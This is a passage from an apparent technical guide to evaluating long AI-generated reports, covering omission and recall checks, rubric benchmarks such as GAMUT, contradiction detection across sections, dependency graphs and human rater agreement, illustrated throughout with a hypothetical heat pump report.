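When statements are compared in pairs, the number of comparisons grows quickly. With 300 claims in the heat pump report and 500 relevant facts in the sources, this method would take about 550,000 comparisons. It was also the least accurate. When Dejl and colleagues checked 50 results by hand, its output was fully correct 48% of the time, compared with 66% for asking questions and 88% for the single prompt. They suggest that statements lose too much context when a model judges them in pairs.

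In a larger automatic test, the single prompt's results varied more with the choice of model, and on a dataset with long source texts the prompt sometimes failed to match two wordings of the same fact. The methods also gave different scores to the same answers, so evaluators can't compare completeness scores from different methods. The most comprehensive model's answers scored 0.71 with questions and 0.83 with the single prompt, probably because the questions covered more small details.

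Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, had much less success with a single prompt. Their own method first looks for claims in the text that share words with the required fact, and a model checks whether any contain it. If none do, the program looks for claims with a similar meaning and checks again. The model can also combine several claims that cover the fact only together. The table shows how well each method's matches agreed with reference labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. LongRecall and the single prompt both used Gemini 1.5 Flash.

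| Method | QAMPARI (lists) | RoMQA (lists) | ExpertQA (paragraphs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single prompt | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

With the single prompt, the model often matched a required fact to itself instead of to anything in the answer. A newer model or a better prompt might avoid this elementary mistake, which could explain why Dejl and colleagues got such different results. Neither study tested a report of 6,000 words. For a text that long, checking the required facts one at a time seems safer, and it shows the reader which facts are missing.

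Any method has difficulty with answers that only partly cover a required fact. One answer in the LongRecall tests correctly described the location of the town of Pittston but didn't mention Luzerne County, which was in the reference. The human annotators counted this as a match, but the models didn't. In most of the disagreements, people accepted matches that models rejected. For the heat pump report, the evaluator would need to decide in advance whether "about £9,000 a home" covers a required fact that also specifies what the price includes.

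### GAMUT

A plain list of facts is a poor way to score answers to some questions. If there are five ways to fund heat pumps, a good report may need to mention only two, and it doesn't matter which. If homes need insulation before installers choose a heat pump, a report that gives those steps in the wrong order is misleading even if it includes both.

GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, tries to deal with this. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, first describe a complete answer using five types of item:

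- *simple knowledge*, a single fact
- a *strict list*, where every entry is required
- a *flexible list*, where the answer needs enough entries but no particular one
- a *process*, where the order of the steps matters
- a *relationship*, such as a comparison or a dependence between two things.

Each item also belongs to one of three tiers. *Answer-Critical* items are essential, *Valuable* items make the answer meaningfully better, and *Context* items are helpful background.

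Fixed rules then turn this description into simple checks that a model judge can assess one at a time. Applied to the heat pump report, with all four items in the Answer-Critical tier, the rules might give this:

| Item | Type | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Installation cost per home | Simple knowledge | 1 Answer-Critical |
| Heat demand, efficiency and electricity price | Strict list | 3 Answer-Critical |
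| Five sources of funding | Flexible list | 1 Answer-Critical ("mentions at least two of these five") and 5 Valuable (one for each source) |
| Survey, insulate, change radiators, install | Process | 5 Answer-Critical (one for each step and one for the order) |

That makes 15 checks, about the average for a GAMUT question. A report that mentions two sources of funding passes the essential check, and each additional source earns a little more. Mentioning a sixth source that isn't on the list has no effect. For flexible lists of more than seven entries, the rules replace the individual checks with a few higher thresholds, so that minor checks don't outweigh the rest. The rules also place optional steps in a process one tier below required ones.

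A relationship becomes one check for the thing the report should connect to, and one for each aspect of the connection. A list or process can also have one check for a *meta-insight*, a general point that no single entry contains, such as that heat pumps save the most in well-insulated homes.

For each check, the judge decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for a tier is

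(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

Suppose a tier has ten checks, and the report meets 6, partly meets 2, misses 1 and contradicts 1. The score is (6 + 1 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 5/11, or 0.45. If the report had left out the fact it got wrong, the score would be 7/10, or 0.70. If it had got that fact right, the score would be 0.80. Leaving the fact out lowers the score by 0.10, and getting it wrong lowers it by 0.35.

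The overall score is a weighted average of the tier scores, with weights of 0.6 for Answer-Critical, 0.3 for Valuable and 0.1 for Context. If the report scores 0.45, 0.60 and 0.20 in those tiers, it scores 0.47 overall. If a question has no checks in one tier, the other tiers share its weight. An answer that meets every Answer-Critical check and no others scores 0.60, which Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues intended as roughly a pass.

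The benchmark has 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One asks what a dish is and how to make it. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Its answers missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%, compared with 68% and 8% for the weakest model. Omission was the main problem for every model, although some omissions occurred because the model didn't recognise what was in the picture. When the questions named the subject, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%.

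Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge instead gave the same ranking, with every score within 1.8 points, so there is little sign that Gemini favoured its own answers when grading. It might still have had an advantage because it also drafted the rubrics, and a model may more easily cover facts that it would itself include in a rubric. Changing the judge can't reveal this because both judges used the same rubrics. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues had a small team revise the drafts by hand over several rounds, which should have reduced the problem. They used that team because a general pool of annotators couldn't improve on the model's versions.

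GAMUT penalises a false statement only if it contradicts something in the rubric. If the heat pump report invented a founding date for a manufacturer, its score would stay the same. An evaluator would need to measure factual precision separately, and giving both figures is more informative than combining them. The heat pump report has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.70, and their harmonic mean, 0.79, would be the same if the two were swapped. The association would want to know whether it had a mostly accurate report with gaps or a fuller one with more mistakes.

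### Why omissions are hard to confirm

A checker needs only one good source to show that a claim is false, but has to look through the whole text to show that something important is missing, and must also argue that it belonged there.

An audit of AI medical scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations, gives some idea of the difference. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collected 565 notes written by three commercial products. A model searched the notes for possible errors. The same model and a second one then reviewed the more important errors and rejected any that had a reasonable defence, with a third model settling disagreements.

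| Possible error | Number reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can check a dose by comparing two numbers, but the last three rows require judgement about what a note should contain or how to word it. The figure for omissions seems to be low mainly because the reviewers doubted their importance. Among the possible errors they rated as highly important, the reviewers confirmed 15.3% of omissions and 15.7% overall.

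The team also had a model examine 40 of the rejected omissions. It attributed about two-thirds of the rejections to the fact being unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and another quarter to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. The second reason would come up often in a long report. If the installation cost is missing from the costs section but appears in an appendix, one evaluator might call it an omission and another poor organisation.

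The results depended heavily on the instructions. When Fox and colleagues told the same reviewing model to keep anything worth correcting, the share it confirmed in a sample of 1,295 possible errors of all kinds rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The two clinicians who checked some of the results seem to have been closer to this lenient standard, because they judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. An omission rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also states what counts as an omission.

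Model judges are also worse at detecting omissions than added or changed information, as the same team found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and asked judges to score each note against the transcript. Across eight versions of the judge, the note with the error scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something had been omitted (counting ties as half). Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or asking the judge several times didn't help much.

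Giving the judge something specific to look for did help. One program listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the judge to follow the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The researchers chose the rules for flagging a note after running the tests, so these figures may be slightly optimistic. Even the better method, the single prompt, missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions. Both methods did badly when a fact missing from one section still appeared under another heading.

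## Finding contradictions and broken dependencies across sections

The heat pump report could pass every test described so far and still reach a conclusion that its own figures rule out. Suppose it makes these claims about the older homes on the Mill Lane estate, each in a different section:

- A heat pump costs £12,000 per home.
- A heat pump saves £800 per home each year.
- The heat pumps will pay for themselves in ten years.

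At £800 a year, recovering £12,000 takes 15 years. But a verifier might find support for all three claims: an installer's quote for the cost, an energy survey for the saving, and a government leaflet about typical homes for the payback. All three would then raise the report's factual precision.

Comparing the claims in pairs doesn't reveal the error either, as with the earlier figures for heat demand and electricity use. The error appears only when someone combines all three and divides.

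### True facts in a false biography

A text can also mislead by joining true facts about different things. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley written by Llama-13b-chat, a model from 2023. The biography says Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was a different man, from American football. FActScore checks each fact separately, so it gives the biography a score of 100%.

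Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's Wikipedia page. In the Hanley biography, all the facts form one group, so D-FActScore checks them against either the swimmer's page or the footballer's, but not both.

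To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, shared on average by 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages. They gave several models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Three hired annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
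| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which made its individual facts accurate, but it rarely indicated that the facts were about different people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

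An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but scored them 4 to 8 points too high. The models are old, and Chiang and Lee chose the names to cause confusion, so the rates are weak evidence about current reports. But the heat pump report could easily make the same mistake if it combined the price of one heat pump with the efficiency of another. Grouping would catch that mistake but not the payback error, because all three claims are about the same homes.

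### Reading the whole text at once

The simplest way to look for contradictions is to give a model the entire text and ask it to quote any passages that conflict. This method isn't limited to comparing pairs of passages, so the model could in principle detect the payback error. But it may stop after finding a few problems, or correctly label a document inconsistent but quote the wrong sentences.

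*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the quoted evidence as well as the verdict. Suppose a model reports the payback problem but quotes only the cost, the payback period and an irrelevant sentence about refrigerants. *Evidence precision* is the share of quoted sentences that belong to the contradiction, here 2/3. *Evidence recall* is the share of the contradiction's sentences that the model quoted, also 2/3. The *evidence hit* is 0 because it requires all three of the contradiction's sentences. Precision is needed too, because a model that quoted the entire report would have perfect recall and a hit.

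Tan and colleagues also propose a method called *redact-and-retry*. A program deletes the sentences the model has reported as inconsistent and asks again until the model finds no more. A final call reviews all the reported sentences and keeps only those that seem inconsistent. For both models tested, GPT-4o and a weaker Llama model, this was the best or nearly the best way to find the right sentences. No method was clearly better at deciding whether a document contained any inconsistency.

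Deleting sentences could hide a problem. If the £800 saving also conflicts with a figure of £650 in an appendix, deleting the £800 sentence makes the appendix look fine. The test documents were also short, averaging about 38 sentences, and had only one or two inconsistent sentences each.

### Pairing likely conflicts

Another approach is to compare only passages that might conflict. *LegalWiz* compares each sentence with the five most similar ones. For 300 claims, this takes at most 1,500 comparisons instead of 44,850. A small model trained to recognise contradictions labels each pair, and GPT-4o then reviews any pair labelled contradictory or labelled with low confidence.

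The researchers looked for six types of conflict, involving dates, numbers, who issued a rule, procedures, reversals of policy, and how widely a rule applies. For example, a policy can't apply both worldwide and only in the Asia-Pacific region. To save time, they filter out sentences of fewer than ten words. This would exclude "The payback period is ten years", though short sentences like this often state a report's main conclusions.

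Human reviewers noticed the planted contradictions in only 43% of cases when they assessed whole documents. When annotators saw two statements from the same document side by side, they agreed 96% of the time on whether the statements conflicted. Finding the two statements therefore seems much harder than judging them, although the documents were synthetic and the 96% measures agreement, not accuracy.

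Once an evaluator has found a contradiction, an outside source may show which side to correct. If one clause in a contract requires 30 days' notice and another 90, and the law requires 90, the first clause is wrong. If the contract gives 30 days throughout, it is consistent but still conflicts with the law. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) separates these problems by having models identify whether a contract contradicts itself or an outside law, and in the second case which law. Likewise, the heat pump report would be consistent but wrong if every section used the same incorrect electricity price.

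### Keeping a running record

An evaluator can also go through the text once and record every important person, place and quantity. For the Mill Lane homes, the record might look like this:

| Quantity | Value | Stated conditions | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per home | £12,000 | Before any grant | 3 |
| Yearly saving per home | £800 | Electricity at 22p per kilowatt-hour | 5 |
| Payback period | 10 years | None | 8 |

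Once the figures are side by side, an ordinary program can do the division. The conditions attached to the figures matter as much as the figures themselves. If a £4,000 grant reduces the cost to £8,000, a ten-year payback is correct, and the only fault is that the report doesn't mention the grant where it gives the payback.

The way the record stores its entries can cause mistakes. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) compares two systems that write long stories one chapter at a time. One rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. The other, NSTAgent, keeps separate entries for characters, past events and unresolved plot points, and can look up earlier chapters.

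In one story, a character called Dr Vale says in Chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. A later version of the summary changed this to "approximately 1963", and Chapter 38 gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. NSTAgent's separate entries generally prevented facts from changing like this. They also stayed fairly compact, with about 18,500 words in the final record for one story of 110,700 words.

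But separate entries can also preserve an error. In another story, NSTAgent named a character Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane four chapters later. It recorded the name Haldane, and later chapters used it. A model judge flagged 15 contradictions in that story, compared with 6 in the version written from a summary.

An evaluator should keep both names in the record, each with a quotation and its location, because replacing old values with new ones deletes the evidence of a contradiction.

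### Which claims rest on which

A running record shows that two figures differ, but not which conclusions depend on them. For that, an evaluator needs a *dependency graph*, in which each claim is a point and arrows lead to it from the claims it relies on. In the Mill Lane example, arrows lead from the cost and the saving to the payback period. The evaluator can then check whether a ten-year payback follows from a cost of £12,000 and a saving of £800 a year.

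This needs far fewer checks than comparing every combination. If 60 of the heat pump report's 300 claims depend on other claims, there are 60 such questions, compared with almost 4.5 million possible groups of three claims.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mathematical reasoning. It defines an answer as *coherently factual* if every claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4 splits each answer into claims, and GPT-4o lists which other claims each one relies on.

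Their program uses the graph to remove doubtful claims. It gives each claim a risk score, which is higher if the claim rarely appears when GPT-4 answers the same question five more times. It then removes claims above a certain risk, along with every claim that relies on a removed one. The researchers set the cut-off using answers that people have already labelled, so that a chosen share of filtered answers should contain no false or unsupported claims. On competition mathematics problems, the program kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of the filtered answers met this standard.

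Rubin-Toles and colleagues also asked a model to complete the filtered answers. At the strictest setting, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the filter accounted for dependencies, but only to 26% when the filter ignored them, perhaps because some remaining steps relied on removed ones. The difference was smaller at the two looser settings.

#### One error or four

A dependency graph also raises the question of how to count errors. Suppose the heat pump report gives the installation cost on the Elm Road estate as £9,000 per home, but the true cost is £11,000. The other inputs are correct.

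| Claim | Correct if the claims it rests on are correct? | Is it correct, along with everything it rests on? |
|---|---|---|
| The estate has 120 homes | Yes | Yes |
| A heat pump costs £9,000 per home | No | No |
| The total cost is £1.08 million | Yes | No |
| A grant will cover half the cost | Yes | Yes |
| The association must pay £540,000 | Yes | No |
| Its budget is £600,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The project is within budget | Yes | No |

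The middle column contains one error and scores 6/7, or 0.86. The last column contains four errors and scores 3/7, or 0.43. At the true price, the association would have to pay £660,000 and exceed its budget.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues had annotators label individual claims by answering the question in the middle column. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses the stricter definition, counting a claim as coherently factual only if it and all the claims it depends on are correct.

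When one error makes three other claims wrong, counting it as a single error is fairer to a model that reasoned correctly after its first mistake, and it shows an editor where to start. But readers also need the total of four to see how much of the report to distrust. It would be sensible to report both, as one root error affecting three other claims.

A conclusion can also be true when the argument for it is wrong. If the association's budget were £700,000, the project would be affordable at either price. A verifier that checked only the conclusion would accept it, but the strict count would still include it as an error. That seems right for a report whose readers may reuse the argument elsewhere, though it is harsh if they only want to know whether to proceed.

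All these counts depend on an accurate graph. An unnecessary arrow makes an error seem to affect unrelated claims, and a missing arrow hides claims that the error does affect. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for longer answers containing many claims. The graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops, because most facts about a person's life don't follow from one another. Newer models may draw better graphs, but much of the heat pump report also consists of independent facts. An evaluator could start with the recommendations and trace only the claims that support them.

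### Contradictions in long stories

Much of the evidence on how often models contradict themselves comes from fiction. This makes sense, because a story's facts are invented and the main test of an eye colour or a date is the rest of the story. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. It divides consistency errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

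- **Timeline and plot**, such as two dates for one event or a subplot that the story abandons
- **Characters**, such as someone forgetting a friend or losing a skill without explanation
- **Setting**, such as a city that moves or magic that breaks its own rules
- **Factual details**, such as changes in appearance, names or quantities
- **Narrative style**, such as an unexplained switch from "I" to "she".

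The benchmark's checker, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, reads each story once per category and extracts passages likely to conflict. It compares them in pairs, then records quotations, their positions and an explanation for every contradiction it finds.

Li and colleagues report errors per 10,000 words to account for differences in story length. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5 wrote about 9,050 words per story and GPT-4o only 1,241, far short of what the prompts requested. GPT-5's rate was 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, and GPT-4o's was 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0.52, and the weakest model, LongAlign-13B, had 3.66.

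The number of errors rose roughly in line with length. Most models had the highest error rate when they had to invent a story from a minimal plot, rather than continue or expand existing material. Errors were most common in factual details and timelines.

The checker also measured how far apart the conflicting passages were, as a share of the story's length:

| Type of contradiction | Average distance |
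|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% |
| Dates | 29.7% |
| Characters' memories | 25.4% |
| Quantities | 23.8% |
| Names | 23.3% |
| Narrator's point of view | 4.7% |

In a 6,000-word report, 23.8% is about 1,400 words, so a checker that reads one section at a time would probably miss many conflicting quantities. The real distances may be greater, because the table includes only detected contradictions, and distant ones are probably harder to detect.

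### The checker against two professional writers

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. The checker found 550 of them. Its precision was 88.4%, the share of its reported errors that were on the list of planted ones. Two professional writers of web novels also read the stories. The paper's text reports that they found 171 errors, but its results table gives an average of 138.5. The larger figure may count every error that at least one of them found.

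| Category | Found by the checker | Found by the writers (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 60.5% | 24.2% |
| Timeline and plot | 60.0% | 20.3% |
| Setting | 57.0% | 9.0% |
| Narrative style | 35.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual details | 62.5% | 6.8% |

This comparison is far too weak to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that automatic checking is more comprehensive and reliable than human judgement. The writers earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days. If each of them read every story in eight-hour days, they had less than five minutes to read each one, copy out the conflicting passages, and classify and explain each error. Just reading an 8,000-word story takes about half an hour. Either these stories were much shorter than the benchmark's usual ones or the writers skimmed them.

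The pay also rewarded speed, since $1 per story comes to $12 an hour at five minutes per story but only $2 an hour at half an hour. The writers did worst on small factual details, as one would expect of people reading quickly. The result shows that a cheap program can beat hurried readers, which is useful because many human evaluations are hurried, but a careful editor might do far better.

Planted errors may also make the checker look better than it is. The Qwen model planted errors from the same five categories that the checker searches one by one. Accidental errors may be vaguer or fit none of the categories, so the checker could well miss more than 45% of them. However, the stories may also have contained accidental contradictions, and the test would have counted correct reports of these as false alarms.

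### Why long stories seem more consistent than they are

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) describes a benchmark of human-written stories with planted plot holes. The best models of the time struggled to find the plot holes, even with more time to reason, and did significantly worse as the stories got longer. The paper also reports more than twice as many plot-hole detections in stories written by models as in the human-written originals, and over 50% more in summaries. These counts include any false alarms.

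Judges miss a larger share of errors in long texts, which distorts the error rates they report. Wan and Chen had a model judge read complete stories that an early version of NSTAgent wrote from 20 prompts. On average, it reported 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The reported rate fell by about half, from 1.78 to 0.91 per 10,000 words. At a constant error rate, the longest stories would have had about 18 contradictions.

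This is probably because the judge missed more contradictions in the longer stories, not because those stories were more consistent. In a separate test, a weaker judge than the one in the main experiments found 93% of planted contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words, but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. Wan and Chen attribute the drop to a judge being unable to list every contradiction in a text that long.

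#### Scoring only the final part

Wan and Chen have the judge read the entire story but report errors only in the last 10,000 words or so. A marker in the text shows where this final window begins. The judge reports a contradiction only if its later half comes after the marker, but the earlier half can be anywhere in the story. The evaluator then divides the number of contradictions by the number of words in the window. With this window, the judge has to list errors from about the same amount of text whether the story has 10,000 words or 100,000.

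With this method, the writing system that relied on summaries got worse as its stories grew. Its rate with DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words in 10,000-word stories to 11.8 in 100,000-word stories. NSTAgent's rate rose from 6.4 to 7.2, with higher values at lengths in between. Judging the whole text at once could easily have made both systems appear to improve with length.

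A stable rate might also mean that the judge was not using the early chapters. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 obvious contradictions in stories of up to 100,000 words. The later half of each contradiction was always in the final window, and the earlier half was up to about 101,000 words before it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge for the main experiments, detected all 120 and categorized 119 correctly. This is good evidence that it could use the early chapters, but not that it would detect subtle contradictions.

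The judge was much less accurate on consistent text. Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements that did not conflict. The judge reported a quarter of them as the type of contradiction being tested, and 79% as some kind of error, usually a change in style caused by the inserted text. It also listed each real contradiction under an average of about four subtypes. Counting the number of subtypes with at least one error reduces this double-counting but doesn't remove it.

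The method doesn't suit one subtype, abandoned plot elements, because a story can introduce a subplot in its first chapter and never return to it. The judge looks for these throughout the story, but the evaluator still divides their number by the length of the final window. This helped raise abandoned plots from 15% to 26% of NSTAgent's errors with GPT-5.6 Luna as stories grew from 10,000 to 100,000 words. Excluding them lowered every error rate but did not change which system was better overall at 20,000 words and above.

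The rate in the final window will probably be higher than the average for the whole story, because the last chapter has far more earlier text to contradict than the second one does. To estimate the total, an evaluator could move the window through the story and score each part in turn. For the heat pump report, each main section could be a window.

#### Rates from different judges

Even for stories of 10,000 words, Wan and Chen's rates are far higher than those of Li and colleagues. Both studies used prompts from the same benchmark and counted error subtypes. In Wan and Chen's study, GPT-5.6 Luna had a rate of 5.4 per 10,000 words when it wrote a story in one go, nearly 50 times the 0.11 that Li and colleagues found for GPT-5. A newer model is very unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the gap must come from the judge and its instructions.

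Wan and Chen tested their judge on 20 stories with and without a marker. The instructions told it to report only errors after the marker, which made no sense for a story without one. Adding a marker before the first chapter, so that the whole story counted, nearly tripled the number of reported errors, and human review showed that the share that were correct hardly changed. The judge found about 38% of the confirmed problems without the marker and about 91% with it. Error rates are therefore comparable only when evaluators use the same judge and the same instructions.

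### Deliberate and apparent contradictions

Some contradictions in a text are deliberate, as when a murderer lies about where he was, two witnesses disagree, or the last chapter reveals that the first was a dream. ConStory-Bench treats whatever comes first as the truth and checks later passages against it, so a surprise ending can count as an error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish twists from mistakes.

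Wan and Chen deal with some of these cases in a separate experiment, where they used a consistency judge to train a small model. They instructed the judge not to count quoted lies, disputed testimony, dreams, figurative language or established supernatural rules as contradictions. An evaluator can apply the same idea by recording who makes each statement. "The butler was in the garden" and "the butler was in the kitchen" conflict if the narrator says both, but "the cook says the butler was in the garden" conflicts with neither.

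Unreliable narrators are harder, because the false statement comes from the narrator, whom readers normally trust. Suppose a narrator claims not to have left the house all night, then mentions the mud on her boots. An evaluator could ask whether removing the contradiction would harm the story. Without the mud, the reader would have no reason to doubt her. But if her eyes are blue in one chapter and green in another, correcting the colour would probably not harm the story.

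This test depends on knowing how the story ends, since Chapter 30 may explain what seemed to be a mistake in Chapter 3. A judge scoring a long story one part at a time should therefore have the later chapters as well as the earlier ones. Some cases will remain unclear, and listing them separately is better than counting them as errors.

Some contradictions in reports are only apparent. The heat pump report might give the heat delivered per unit of electricity as 3 units according to the manufacturer, but 2.5 in field trials. As long as it names both sources, the disagreement is useful information for the reader. The report becomes inconsistent if the section on running costs uses 3, the section on carbon emissions uses 2.5, and neither explains why.

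## How human raters disagree about helpfulness and comprehensiveness

Suppose a second model writes a report on heat pumps, and the housing association asks several people which of the two is more helpful. They may disagree because a finance director and a tenants' representative need different things from a report, or because a rater skimmed the reports or misread the instructions. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much the raters disagree and then find out why.

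### Agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Two people who tossed coins to choose between the reports would agree half the time, so raw agreement of 71.4% is less impressive than it sounds. *Kappa* measures how far raters get from chance agreement (0) towards perfect agreement (1):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

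If both choices are equally likely, chance agreement is 0.5, and 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.214/0.5, or 0.43.

*Cohen's kappa* is for two raters and estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. If one rater picks the longer report in 70 of 100 comparisons and the other picks it in 60, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54. They would have to agree on 74 comparisons to reach the same kappa of 0.43. *Fleiss' kappa* is for three or more raters, who needn't be the same people for every item. It estimates chance agreement from each answer's share of all the ratings.

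*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing ratings and take account of how far apart two scores are. In the usual version for numerical scores, a gap of six points counts 36 times as much as a gap of one.

All these measures can mislead when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 reports is readable. Each says yes to 97, and they agree on 94. The agreement expected by chance is 0.942, so kappa is −0.03, slightly worse than chance, although the raters disagreed about only six reports. In *MARCH* (2025), almost all the raters said yes to a question about the quality of long answers, and Fleiss' kappa was low although raw agreement was very high. Evaluators should therefore report both kappa and raw agreement.

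### Three experts on each pair of reports

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected expert preferences on 5,651 pairs of deep research reports. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair. Raw agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. All three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

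Agreement between experts, measured by kappa, was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If two choices were equally likely, experts disagreed about 25% of the time on law, where agreement was highest, and about 33% of the time on the arts.

Raters had to read both reports in full before comparing them, and the researchers flagged any pair that a rater judged in less than three minutes. One pair in twenty was a hidden test with a known answer, and raters who got more than a fifth of these wrong had to stop and retrain.

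The pairs were also deliberately hard to compare. The researchers generated several reports on each question and kept only the two best, so the results are weak evidence of how often experts would agree when comparing a good report with a bad one. The agreement figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4 and gave pairs that failed their audits to new raters.

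Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how often a model could predict the experts' preferences. Their best model reached 65.7%. But the model has to predict the majority choice of three experts, which is more stable than the choice of one. If every pair had one answer that each expert preferred 83% of the time, two experts would agree on about 71% of pairs, but a model that always picked that answer would match the majority 92% of the time. The limit would be as low as 71% only if the experts all agreed on some pairs and chose more or less at random on the rest. The true limit is probably between 71% and 92%.

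### Five experts and six research systems

ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, scores reports on computer science questions. A model judge rates each report on four qualities and averages the results:

- *answer relevance*, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- *answer recall*, the share of necessary points that the report covers
- *citation precision*, the share of citations that support their claims
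- *citation recall*, the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Hwang and colleagues compared these scores with the judgements of five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. The experts worked in three settings and always read three reports on the same question, which gave three pairs to compare.

| Setting | Questions | Task | Time per question | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
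| Overall preference | 200, assigned at random | Rank the reports, with ties allowed | 45 to 50 minutes | 600, each judged by two experts |
| Near-expert | 20, which four of the experts chose as closest to their fields | Rate relevance, coverage and citations, then rank | 90 minutes | 60 |
| Deep-expert | 25, which the five experts wrote about topics they knew intimately | Rate relevance, coverage and citations, then rank | 90 minutes | 75 |

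In the first setting, two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. This is not directly comparable with the 71.4% above, because these experts could also call a tie, and the researchers counted a disagreement if one called a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that agreement rises to 82.9% when such cases get half credit. But half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement were of this kind, so the researchers probably gave full credit. If so, one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner in about 28% of pairs, and the two picked opposite winners in about 17%.

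The model's overall scores matched an expert's verdict on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as two experts agreed with each other. The scores were better at ranking systems than single reports. Their Kendall's tau correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.40 for the six systems' average scores and 0.25 for single reports. This means that the model and the experts put roughly 70% of pairs of systems in the same order, but only about 62% of pairs of reports. Averaging over many reports cancels out some of the noise in individual judgements.

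Much of the disagreement between the model and the experts about the systems came from one system, Elicit, which the model ranked second and the experts ranked fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.70, but with only six systems, a single one can change the correlation a great deal. Putting all the reports into a common format may have made Elicit's harder to read.

Hwang and colleagues also conclude that the model judges more like a near-expert than a deep expert. Its overall score matched the preferences of near-experts on 39 of 60 pairs (65.0%) and those of deep experts on 43 of 75 (57.3%). This is weak evidence because the samples are small, the two groups judged different questions, and one group saw a different system in place of Elicit. When the experts rated relevance directly, the model agreed more with the deep experts (54.7%) than with the near-experts (43.3%).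 Only one expert judged each report in these two settings, so the study can't show whether deeper knowledge makes experts agree more with one another.

The experts gave different weight to relevance, coverage and citations, and also to organisation and flow, which the benchmark doesn't score.

### Telling the causes apart

A useful first step in finding out why raters disagree is to give each rater some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Raters who skimmed, or who saw little difference between the reports, will often change their choices, while raters with different needs or knowledge will mostly repeat theirs.

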